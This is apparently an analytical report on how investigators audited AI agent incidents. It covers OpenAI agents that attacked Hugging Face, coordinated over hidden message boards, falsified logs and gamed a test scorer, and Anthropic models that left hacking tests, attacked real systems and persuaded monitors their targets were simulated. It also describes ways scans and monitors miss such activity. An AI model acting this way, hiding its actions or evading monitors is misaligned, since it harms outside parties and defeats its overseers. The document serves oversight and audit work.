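OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the flaws that agents exploited. This is a sensible way to find relevant transcripts, but it doesn't show how many others exist.

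On their second visit, August 5 and 6, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could match only three of the 15 to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and matched six. It also repeated the test with 2,000 messages, which it narrowed to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of these to an agent in the transcripts. Since its search probably missed some, the true share was roughly 30%.

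The first test was too small to give a precise estimate. Six out of 15 is 40%, but the 95% range runs from 16% to 68%, so the set might have held most of the attack. With 300 messages, the range around 25% is only about 20% to 30%. The increase from three to six also shows that a message may go untraced even when its transcript is in the set, because the search can overlook it. Such misses make coverage look worse than it is.

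The investigators warned OpenAI in their August 7 draft that they could be missing important events because the set of transcripts seemed to hold a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI replied on August 12 with its own, larger test and invited them to return and study a fuller set.

For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts. These were all the transcripts from July 7 to 13 of ExploitGym, the hacking test involved, that contained the board's location followed by "zz". Agents started their messages with these letters, probably because their usual tool for listing entries sorted them in reverse alphabetical order, putting these messages at the top. Some of the 1,196 were already in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300. A selection rule like this is easier to assess than a list of suspicious terms, because an outsider can tell which runs it leaves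 out.

### What the smaller set had hidden

After the second visit, the investigators could sort the messages into basic types, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With the fuller set of transcripts, they could see which agents had written and read a message and what those agents were doing at the time. This let them work out the order of events in the agents' large joint projects.

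The word "PHASEONE" appeared often on the board, and the investigators had at first taken it for a stage of some project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organized much of the effort to fool the test's scorer. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE. Until the third visit, the investigators had not been sure that a name on the board always referred to the same agent.

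The investigators also learned on the third visit that agents had falsified some commands in their transcripts. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that on the second-to-last day they discovered the agents' efforts to manipulate their logs. More data may not have been the only reason for the discovery. On that visit they also ran a new search for tampering, which an earlier search for deception had missed, so some of the falsified commands may already have been in the smaller set.

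### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators repeated the test with the fuller set, but first had to decide what to sample. The relevant part of the package store held about 20 million files and directories, of which 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz". The investigators and an OpenAI researcher examined the rest and saw no sign of deliberate communication, although most seemed to come from agents trying to cheat.

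About 87% of the "zz" entries were fragments of files. Entries had a character limit, so an agent sharing a file had to split it into hundreds or thousands of pieces. A random sample of all the entries would have been mostly fragments, and a few agents that sent large files could have dominated it. The investigators instead drew 100 messages that were not part of a file, all from July 7 to 13.

They then had an AI model search every transcript for the command that posted each message, and told it to try other methods if the first attempt failed. It found the exact command for 93 messages. For another six it found the agent but not the command, and for one it found neither.

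| What the search found | Messages out of 100 | Exact 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The command that posted the message | 93 | 86% to 97% |
| At least the agent responsible | 99 | 95% to nearly 100% |

These ranges follow from the binomial distribution; Wijk and colleagues do not give them. They conclude that agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain "a bit over 90%" of it.

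The first conclusion is a little stronger than the sample alone can support, and "probably more than 95%" would be safer. If agents outside the dataset had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would contain at most one of theirs about 4% of the time. If they had written 3%, this would happen about 19% of the time. The investigators also describe four of the six partial matches as only likely. If all four were wrong, 95 of the 100 messages would match, with a range of 89% to 98%.

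The second conclusion fits the sample well, but the transcripts could lack the commands behind anywhere from one message in 35 to one in seven.

The reasons for the six partial matches show how activity went missing. Three messages appeared on the board 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after their agent's transcript had ended. Two came from periods that a reset had erased. One had no explanation, and one came from an agent's script, but the search could not find when the script posted it. These add up to seven, probably because one message, which a background script posted three and a half hours after the last entry in its agent's transcript, fits two descriptions.

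That script also shows that a late message does not always mean a transcript is incomplete, because the agent may have finished its run while its script kept working.

### How the investigators dated the commands

To tell whether a message falls in a gap, investigators need to know when the agent was active. The transcripts did not date individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They estimated the times of the actions in between by assuming each step took equally long.

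Hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbors tests how accurate the estimated times are. In about 139,000 such tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so most of the tests were easy cases with another known time close by. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, and errors were more likely near the start or end of a transcript, where investigators most need to know whether something is missing.

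OpenAI also supplied the correct times for 20 actions. For ten of these actions, the investigators had read the times directly from the transcripts, and those times were accurate to within seconds. Their estimates for the other ten were accurate to within a few minutes.

### A second estimate, from resets

Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment on a computer. A reset returned the container to an earlier state and erased the agent's recent activity from its transcript and memory, but messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board. Both messages that the search linked to resets came from the same agent, which later remarked in its chain of thought on seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending.

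The investigators also estimated these losses without tracing messages, by taking the resets whose duration they could estimate fairly confidently and assuming the others were similar. This gave a loss of 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the board. The investigators think this figure overstates the lost activity, which they put at 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers cannot check the adjustment.

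Message tracing offers some support for the estimate of 3% to 4%, which is well within the range of 0.2% to 7% implied by two lost messages out of 100. If resets had erased 7.5% of messages, a sample of 100 would include two or fewer erased messages only about 2% of the time. The comparison is rough, because an agent may run for a long time without posting anything.

The agreement is valuable because the two methods can fail in different ways. Tracing fails if the search overlooks a command or credits the wrong agent. The reset estimate does not depend on finding any message, but it fails if the resets with known durations were unusual. If resets lost 3% or 4% of messages, rather than the 2% in the sample, the share with a recorded command would fall from 93% to about 92% or 91%, which is close to the investigators' "a bit over 90%."

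The reset estimate can't confirm the rest of the result, though, because it doesn't cover transcripts that ended early or agents that were missing altogether.

### Why the missing part may matter more

The missing activity was spread unevenly over the agents' runs, and some of it came from the ends, when agents would have submitted their answers. Wijk and colleagues saw less submission activity than they expected. They think missing endings are one reason, along with a large group of agents that stopped suddenly on July 12. An investigator studying how agents finally tried to cheat therefore could not assume that the transcripts held 90% of the relevant commands.

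Resets cause a similar problem. Some agents tried to force a reset, and if one had succeeded, the reset might have erased the commands that caused it. The investigators think it unlikely that any attempt succeeded, because agents discussed their attempts on the board and reported a long series of failures.

### Agents that posted little or nothing

A sample of messages can be used to estimate what share of the messages the transcripts hold, but not what share of the agents they cover. Suppose 1,150 agents post 60 messages each and another 50 post two each. If the transcripts of those 50 were missing, investigators would lack 4% of the agents but only about 0.1% of the messages. A random sample of 100 messages would probably include none of the missing ones.

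An agent that posted nothing could not appear in the sample. If it had read the board, the search for the board's location should still have found its transcript. But both the sample and the search would have missed an agent that worked alone and never visited the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Of the 1,300 transcripts, only the hundred or so that came solely from the earlier set could include such an agent, because OpenAI had chosen that set by signs of intrusion.

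### Communication outside the main board

The main board was one of several places where agents communicated. Another had appeared about five hours earlier. Agents requested discussion pages with invented names from a software-hosting site, and the package store saved those names where others could read them. Cotra counts two more boards in the same store and at least two places on the open internet.

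OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through the package store. Wijk and colleagues found this consistent with what they saw but did not check it carefully. If the figure is exactly 95%, and the transcripts contain the commands behind 93% of the main board's messages, then they contain between 88% and 93% of all such communication, depending on whether they contain none of the communication on the other boards, all of it, or something in between.

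Agents also communicated outside the store. OpenAI describes a script that agents installed on Hugging Face's machines. It collected new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results there. An agent in a separate run later read four of the result files. Agents also kept shared files in the outside storage account that later led OpenAI's responders to Hugging Face. The investigators' scans of the transcripts suggest that such channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication, but the investigators did not measure the share.

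The investigators may also have missed some communication channels. In one search, they looked specifically for communication outside the main board but missed messages that agents were leaving in the descriptive fields of stored files. They found those messages by chance while searching for deleted ones.

On July 20, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories in the package store that agents had used for message-board communication. The investigators' copy came from only one part of the store. Some of the 311 may date from after July 13, and the count does not measure how much communication each one carried. The count is still a reason to check the 95% estimate before relying on it.

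### Other dates and deleted messages

Almost all of Wijk and colleagues' data comes from July 7 to 13, so their percentages apply only to that week. The copy of the board runs until July 19, but they did not have the transcripts for the later messages.

They saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI switched to a new package store. OpenAI told them the switch had erased the earlier message board. But according to OpenAI's technical report, responders preserved the old store's storage when they took it offline. If that storage includes the earlier messages, and the transcripts still exist, somebody could repeat the test for June.

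The sample also could not include any messages that agents had deleted before OpenAI copied the board. The files on the board provide a partial check. Many file fragments were numbered, and some of their names included the total, like "page 3 of 40." The number of fragments on the board usually matched the total when one was given, so the copy is unlikely to have lost many entries at random. This match is much weaker evidence against deliberate deletion, because an agent hiding something would probably delete a particular message and leave the files alone.

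### Repeating the test elsewhere

Investigators can use the same method whenever agents leave traces in a system that keeps its own records, such as a code-hosting site or a gateway that logs outgoing web requests.

1. Choose a second record that does not depend on the transcripts. Set the dates and the type of event to count.
2. Decide what counts as one event, so that a file in 1,000 pieces does not count 1,000 times. Decide also whether a match requires the exact command or only the agent.
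3. Draw events at random and search all the transcripts for each one. Mix in some events whose commands are already known, to see how often the search misses a command that is there.
4. Sort the failures by cause. A missing transcript, a transcript that ends early and a reset call for different remedies.
5. Draw a second sample by agent, taking one event from each name selected, so that agents that posted little have the same chance of inclusion as the busiest ones.
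6. Repeat the test in the other direction. Draw commands from the transcripts that should have left an entry in the second record, and check whether the entry is there.

The last step can reveal deletions and allows a capture-recapture estimate of what is missing from both records. Suppose 93% of the messages on a board have a matching command, and 98% of the commands that successfully posted a message have a matching entry on the board. If the losses are independent, 7% of 2% of all messages, or about one in 700, are missing from both. The true share would be higher if an intruder could erase messages from both records.

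The number of events to draw, n, depends on the expected coverage, p, and the acceptable margin of error, d, both written as decimals. The usual approximation for a 95% range is n = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / d². A first sample of about 50 events can give a rough value for p.

| Margin of error | Events needed if coverage is about 93% | Events needed if coverage is about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 100 | 385 |
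| 3 percentage points | 280 | 1,070 |
| 2 percentage points | 630 | 2,400 |
| 1 percentage point | 2,500 | 9,600 |

These numbers barely depend on the size of the record. A board with a million messages needs about the same sample as one with 60,000.

Sometimes investigators only want to show that coverage is above a certain level. To be 95% confident that coverage is at least 95%, they need to trace every event in a sample of 59, or all but one in a sample of 93. Wijk and colleagues traced 99 out of 100 messages to an agent, which narrowly meets this standard. To show with the same confidence that coverage is at least 99%, they would have had to trace all of 299 messages, or all but one of 473.

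## Searching very large sets of transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute's test had only 122 runs, so people could read them all. But a developer that wants to know whether its models have ever broken into a real system may have hundreds of millions of runs to search, so software has to do nearly all the reading. The investigators then have to judge how much the software missed.

### Anthropic's three searches

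Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that until July 2026 it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were over, although it monitored some high-risk tests closely. If it had sampled one run in ten, it would have had a 48% chance of missing all seven runs now known to involve break-ins.

The first full search began on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. At ten minutes per run, one person would have needed nearly 12 years of full-time work to read them. Anthropic instead used an "agentic search", in which AI agents did the searching, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

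While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, Anthropic noticed that this search had missed a set of tests with internet access. That set included the fourth incident, a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also found a way onto the internet, entered an outside party's machine, and used a password it found there to gain administrator access.

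The investigators missed this action because the run was outside the set they searched, which is the first of the four ways to miss an action. A reader of the July report could not have seen the problem, since the number of runs in a search doesn't show how many it left out.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company, and in the January run the model found the same route to the internet as in one of the others. If Anthropic had listed every run of that company's tests, whether or not anyone thought they had internet access, the list would probably have included the missing January run. The company's records could have provided a second count of the runs.

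The third search covered about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as the first. It included all transcripts from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many tests unrelated to hacking, the practice tasks used to train models, and the logs of "subagents" (helpers that an agent starts). A filter selected the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that contained signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this scan found no new cases "of similar or worse severity."

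That statement has two limits. The scan covered many of the tests unrelated to hacking, but Anthropic does not list the ones it left out. Anthropic also does not say how many milder cases the scan found. In August, a separate check of recent internal tests had found models using various misconfigurations, though Anthropic says none of these led to a break-in outside the test environment. A count of such cases would help because an outside investigator might draw the line between mild and severe elsewhere.

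### What it means that the scan found the known incidents

The scan found all four known incidents, but its recall could still be as low as about 47%. Counting the seven runs separately would raise this lower bound to 65%, but four of them were similar attacks on the same company, so they are closer to one test than to four.

Even the 47% figure holds only if unknown incidents resemble the known ones. Anthropic designed the scan after it had found all four, and they had a lot in common, including the company that built the tests and the misconfigured internet access. If Anthropic built the filter with these cases in mind, finding them again shows mainly that the transcripts were in the set, the filter passed them on, and Claude recognized them. It is weak evidence of how the scan would handle a different kind of incident.

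A two-stage scan can also miss an incident at either stage. If the filter passes 90% of incidents and the reviewer recognizes 80% of those, the scan finds 72%. Having the reviewer report every doubtful transcript would raise too many false alarms, because nearly all of the 9.2 million transcripts contain no incident. If it wrongly reported one in 1,000, people would have 9,200 false alarms to check, which would take 2,300 hours at 15 minutes each. A stricter reviewer would raise fewer false alarms but miss more incidents.

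Human reviewers can also miss real cases by dismissing correct reports. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### Why reading at random is not enough

When misconduct is common, a small random sample will usually include some. In the UK institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, so ten runs picked at random would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of those nine. But at Anthropic, the seven known runs with break-ins make up only about one in every 69 million transcripts the company scanned.

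Suppose people read a random 1,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the filter did not pass, and find no incident. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the 472 million contain one. That could still be as many as about 1.4 million transcripts.

| Random transcripts read, all clean | Transcripts that could still contain an incident |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 million |
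| 100,000 | 14,000 |
| 10 million | 140 |
| 122 million | 10 |

At half an hour per transcript, the sample in the first row would take 500 hours to review. An AI reviewer could read ten million transcripts, but the limit would then depend on the AI's recall, which is one of the things the sample was supposed to test.

A sample of 1,000 is more useful if the readers look for something more common than a break-in. The filter was meant to catch signs of internet access, so they can look for those signs in the transcripts it rejected. If 1% of the rejected transcripts showed internet access, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include some. If the sample included none, up to 1.4 million of the rejected runs could still have had access. About one run in 23,500 involved a break-in in the July search, and at that rate 1.4 million runs would include about 60 with break-ins.

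This limit is much lower than 1.4 million, but it holds only if the July rate applies elsewhere. The true rate is probably lower in ordinary tasks, because the July runs were hacking tests whose prompts told Claude to attack something. It could be higher if the filter tends to miss runs in which an agent covered its tracks.

### Working out what the filter would miss

With hundreds of millions of transcripts, investigators can't read enough of them to be confident that they haven't missed anything. Their confidence has to come mostly from knowing how the filter works. They should ask how a model could attack a real system without leaving any of the signs that the filter looks for.

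A filter for internet access could miss some of what an agent did. The agent might run a script that assembles a web address from pieces, so that the full address never appears, or the part of the transcript that contained the address might be missing. If the agent reached the internet through another machine, as OpenAI's agents did through the company's package store, some of its commands might name only the internal machine. The agent might also attack the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they took control of some of OpenAI's cloud computers, and it might not need a public address to do so.

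Investigators can test each possibility by writing a short example and running it through the filter. If the filter misses it, they can add a rule and scan all the transcripts again, which takes far less work than having people read them.

An outsider can't do this for Anthropic's filter without knowing its exact rules. Web addresses are common in ordinary programming work, so a filter that passed only 2% of the transcripts probably required more than an address. Anthropic does not describe any further condition, but if one exists, it could cause the filter to miss cases.

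Investigators can also check test environments. Thousands of runs may share one environment, and if its network logs show no outgoing traffic, investigators can rule out internet access for all of those runs. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly. These logs are better evidence than the environment's settings, because somebody may have changed the settings since the runs, and because agents can escape from an environment that was supposed to be closed, as OpenAI's did.

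### How AI reviewers performed at OpenAI

A person or an AI model still has to read the transcripts that pass the filter. Wijk and colleagues give the best account of how AI reviewers perform in a real investigation. They had only about 1,300 transcripts, but many were millions of tokens (words or fragments of words) long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

The investigators ran twelve "classifier sweeps", each of which searched every transcript for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face, deleting messages or trying to alert humans. In each sweep, a model read as much of a transcript as it could handle at once, listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, investigated some transcripts further, and wrote a report. The estimate that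 about 700 agents took part in the attack comes from one of these sweeps.

The sweep for deception missed the falsified commands, and Wijk and colleagues came across them only during follow-up work on that sweep. They then added a sweep for tampering, which led them to the 96 affected transcripts but missed others, including those of PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the main message board. They think it missed these mostly because the falsification was complex and happened in background processes that were hard for the reviewer to follow. The true number is therefore probably somewhat higher than 96.

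A falsified command is a form of deception, but a reviewer looking for deception may not notice that a command returned the wrong word. Investigators should therefore describe what the behavior would look like in a transcript and run a separate sweep for each form they can think of. The criteria also affect the counts. The tampering sweep put the share of agents interested in tampering at 20% or more, but earlier estimates with looser criteria, which included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%.

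The sweeps also produced false positives. The one for agents that considered alerting humans reported ten cases, of which only three to six were real. A list of ten is easy to correct by hand, but the investigators could not do this for everything. Their AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had no time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. An AI reviewer may therefore find something important that no person reads about.

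### Reviewers that take the agent's side

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and labeled it "isolated diagnostics." The reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When Wijk and colleagues had another AI agent review the case, it responded that the first reviewer might have overstated the problem. One reason it gave was that the other agents on the message board had approved the submission, but their approval does not excuse it.

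The AI agents also made more ordinary errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which was too little time for people to cover the material.

Anthropic measured a similar problem when it tested several of its detectors on the first three incidents. One was an offline monitor, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 and a second filter to review an agent's activity afterwards. Another was the "auto mode" of its programming tool Claude Code, which blocks dangerous actions. It also tested the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking. The percentages below show the share of the model's actions or turns that each detector flagged.

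| Detector | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, shown the reasoning | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Caught |
| Offline monitor, not shown the reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Not caught |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Hacking classifiers | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |

Mythos 5 kept writing that the systems it attacked were simulated, which led the monitor to treat its actions as permitted. Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, commands and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

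Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect for the research model. The monitor caught that incident, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm it was doing and described it in its reasoning. The harm was hard to recognize from the commands and results alone. Investigators would have had to search both with and without the reasoning to find both this incident and the one involving Mythos 5.

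Investigators also can't solve the problem by examining every transcript with at least one flag. The Mythos 5 run had about 1,880 actions, so a monitor that flagged 1% of them would produce roughly 19 flags. But if the monitor also wrongly flagged 1% of innocent actions, 99% of innocent runs with 500 actions would have at least one flag.

The hacking classifiers flagged every incident, but also many actions from before the models reached the internet. They detect hacking, which every hacking test involves, so they can't distinguish an incident from an ordinary test. Auto mode instead missed most of what the research model did, possibly because it is instructed not to block intended hacking exercises.

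The scan of 481 million transcripts caught the Mythos 5 incident despite the reasoning that had persuaded the offline monitor. Anthropic has not published the scan reviewer's instructions. The scan may have succeeded because the reviewer was asked about facts, such as whether Claude had reached an outside system, whereas the monitor had to judge whether the behavior was acceptable. A factual question gives a reviewer less reason to rely on the agent's explanation.

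When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each command in isolation, the copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. A reviewer that sees the results before the agent's account of them may therefore be harder to mislead.

### What better checks would cost

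Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in API credits for model use, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free and raised the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, reading them all once would have taken at least 98 minutes at the original limit and at least ten minutes at the higher one.

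At $300 each, reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts that passed Anthropic's filter would cost about $2.8 billion. The actual cost was surely far lower, because most transcripts are much shorter and the $400,000 paid for many repeated analyses. But even at one cent each, having a model read all 481 million transcripts would cost $4.8 million, so it makes sense to start with a cheap filter and spend some of the savings on testing it.

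Planting known incidents among the transcripts is probably the most efficient way to check a scan. If the scan finds all of 59 planted incidents, its recall for incidents like those is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Anthropic already has transcripts it could use from 150 simulated hacking tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of them, or about 120 runs. Someone would have to remove any signs of the simulation before planting these transcripts. Investigators should also plant harder cases, such as an attack with no visible web address, one with a persuasive false explanation, and one spread over several transcripts. They should report recall for each kind separately, because a high average could hide a kind that the scan always misses.

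A reviewer model from a different developer is less likely to share the habits of the agent under investigation. Anthropic used Claude to review other Claude models, and OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts that included those of its own copies. But developers may not want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, and the competitor's safeguards may block its model from reading about hacking. Safeguards caused this problem for Wijk and colleagues when they used GPT-5.6 Sol, until OpenAI gave them access without those safeguards. They call that access crucial to their work. Anthropic's classifiers reacted to each of the three incident transcripts within the first 7,000 tokens. A developer could instead run a publicly available model on its own computers, though that model might be worse at reviewing transcripts.

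Two reviewer models from different developers may still miss the same things because both learned from similar text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Reviewing each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would catch both the Mythos 5 incident and the research model incident. This would cost up to twice as much and produce more false alarms. Investigators could limit the cost by doing this only for hacking tests and other runs in which an agent could have reached something valuable.

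People should still read some transcripts at random, preferably from those that passed the filter and that Claude then cleared. An incident involving the internet is more likely to be there than among the transcripts the filter rejected, and reading only what Claude reported would reveal false alarms but not misses. If 1,000 random transcripts from the cleared group were clean, the upper limit on missed cases would be about 28,000 instead of 1.4 million. That is still far too high to rule out a handful of break-ins, but the readers would also learn what kinds of mistakes Claude makes, and could plant cases to measure them.

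### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on September 9 that METR would investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement ran for an initial eight weeks and could be extended. It gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. This access could let METR check how Anthropic drew up its list of runs and what happened in those runs.

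METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research, which is a different question, but it shows how little of the evidence readers may get to see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was still allowed to publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

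A report on the incidents with similar redactions could call Anthropic's search thorough without letting readers check the reasons. To judge the search, readers would need to know how Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs, why the missing set was not among them, what rule the filter applied to the 481 million transcripts, and how many planted cases of each kind the scan could find.

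## Working out what the agent was trying to do

Even with a complete list of an agent's actions, investigators would not know what it was trying to achieve. They need at least a rough idea of its goal, because that affects where they look next. An agent that only wanted to finish its task probably did little that the task doesn't explain, but an agent with another goal may have pursued it somewhere nobody has checked.

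### Many goals fit the same actions

Suppose the burglar at the accounting office finds three drawers, labeled tax files, blank checks and stamps, and has time to open only one. She opens the tax files. Here are three sets of values that would explain her choice:

| Tax files | Blank checks | Stamps | What she would do if the tax drawer were locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Leave |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | Take the checks |
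| 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |

In each row, no drawer is worth more to her than the one she opened, so her choice fits all three.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this problem mathematically in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They asked which goals would fit the behavior of an agent that always acts in the best way for its goal. A goal fits if, in every situation, no other action would have led to a higher expected total reward. Many goals usually fit, and a goal that values everything equally fits any behavior. To choose among them, Ng and Russell preferred goals that made the agent's choices clearly better than the alternatives and that used small rewards. These preferences produce a definite answer, but it may not be the agent's actual goal.

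The burglar may also have wanted the checks and misread the labels. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that allowing for mistakes makes the problem much harder. They write an agent's behavior as p(R), where R is what the agent values and p is how it turns those values into actions. For any behavior and any R, some p produces that behavior from that R. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that the agent values the opposite of what it seems to want and always does the worst thing for its own goals.

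Investigators cannot work out what an agent was trying to do from its behavior alone, even if they know what it would do in every possible situation. They also have to assume something about how it reasons and what mistakes it makes. For example, an AI agent that attacks a real company may have been trying to avoid harm and misjudged its situation, or it may have understood the situation well enough and carried on regardless.

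### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic blamed a misjudgment, because Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought. The company described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) accordingly reported that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded its malicious package "believing it was part of a simulation."

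In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now thinks the models showed biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were doing) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). It considers both failures of alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given.

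The two explanations call for different remedies. If the models had only held a false belief because of a misconfigured network, fixing the network would have been enough. A model that interprets evidence to suit its task also needs different training.

Anthropic based its new explanation on four methods, which it applied most thoroughly to the Mythos 5 run. The model's task was to break into a fictional company. The model read that one of the company's users regularly installed a package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, so it decided to publish malicious code under that name. It spent most of the run trying to register an account, which led it to look for a phone number and money to pay for one. After it published the package, one of the real systems that installed it leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's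 database.

### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought reveals its reasons only if the model writes them down honestly. At action 81 of 1,881, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet." At the next action, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but concluded that the internet was probably simulated. An investigator who assumed this reasoning was honest would reach Anthropic's July explanation.

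The fresh copies of the model described earlier took 79% of the command results as evidence of a real system. Anthropic found that during the run, the model did so for about 1%, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%. Anthropic counts three clear cases in the 1% and calls them 1% of all actions, but three out of 1,881 would be only 0.2%, so the percentages probably refer to a smaller set of about 270.

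Mythos 5 could evidently recognize the evidence that the internet was real, but bias may not explain all of the gap between it and the fresh copies. Its instructions had said it had no internet access, which gave it good reason to expect a simulation, and the fresh copies did not see those instructions. It is more worrying that the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real. In five places, it responded to signs that it was by writing that its next step would work either way, though it was not considering a harmful action in any of them.

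### Asking follow-up questions

Investigators can also cut off a transcript at some point, insert a question from a person, and see how the model answers. They have to assume that the answer reflects what the model could recognize at that moment.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Over the same period, the model saw more evidence that the internet was real.

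The answers also depended on who the model thought would read them. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that the operators would not see, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people, though it notes the effect is not large. A promise of privacy may instead encourage a model to mention doubts regardless of what it has seen. Investigators could check this by asking the same private question about a system that really is simulated.

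When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when asked. Anthropic concludes that at least one answer in each contradictory pair was not an honest report. The model could instead have changed its mind, but it had received no new evidence.

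Some questions lead a model to a conclusion it had not reached before. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorized to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorized it, and whether that authorization covered a real company's production system, it conceded every time that it had no permission. The model could work out the limits of its authorization, but it may not have done so during the attack, since in replays of key moments it questioned ownership or authorization only 1.5% of the time.

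### Rerunning edited transcripts

Investigators can test what an agent was trying to do by resampling, which means replaying an edited transcript many times. For example, they can edit the transcript to block access to what the agent seemed to be after, then see what the model does next. This method does not depend on the model's account of itself, but the results can mislead investigators if the edits are unconvincing or if the model simply continues misconduct that is already in the transcript.

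If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have made it stop. In replays, Anthropic added such evidence just before the model committed to uploading the package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as without the added evidence, so the evidence had much less effect on its actions than on what it wrote.

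The model's belief that it was probably in a simulation still had some influence, so the July explanation was not entirely wrong. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. But the model needed to be nearly certain that the host was real before it would stop, which is reckless even if it sincerely thought a simulation was more likely.

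Mythos 5 also tended to continue what it had started. When Anthropic reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays, but it stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

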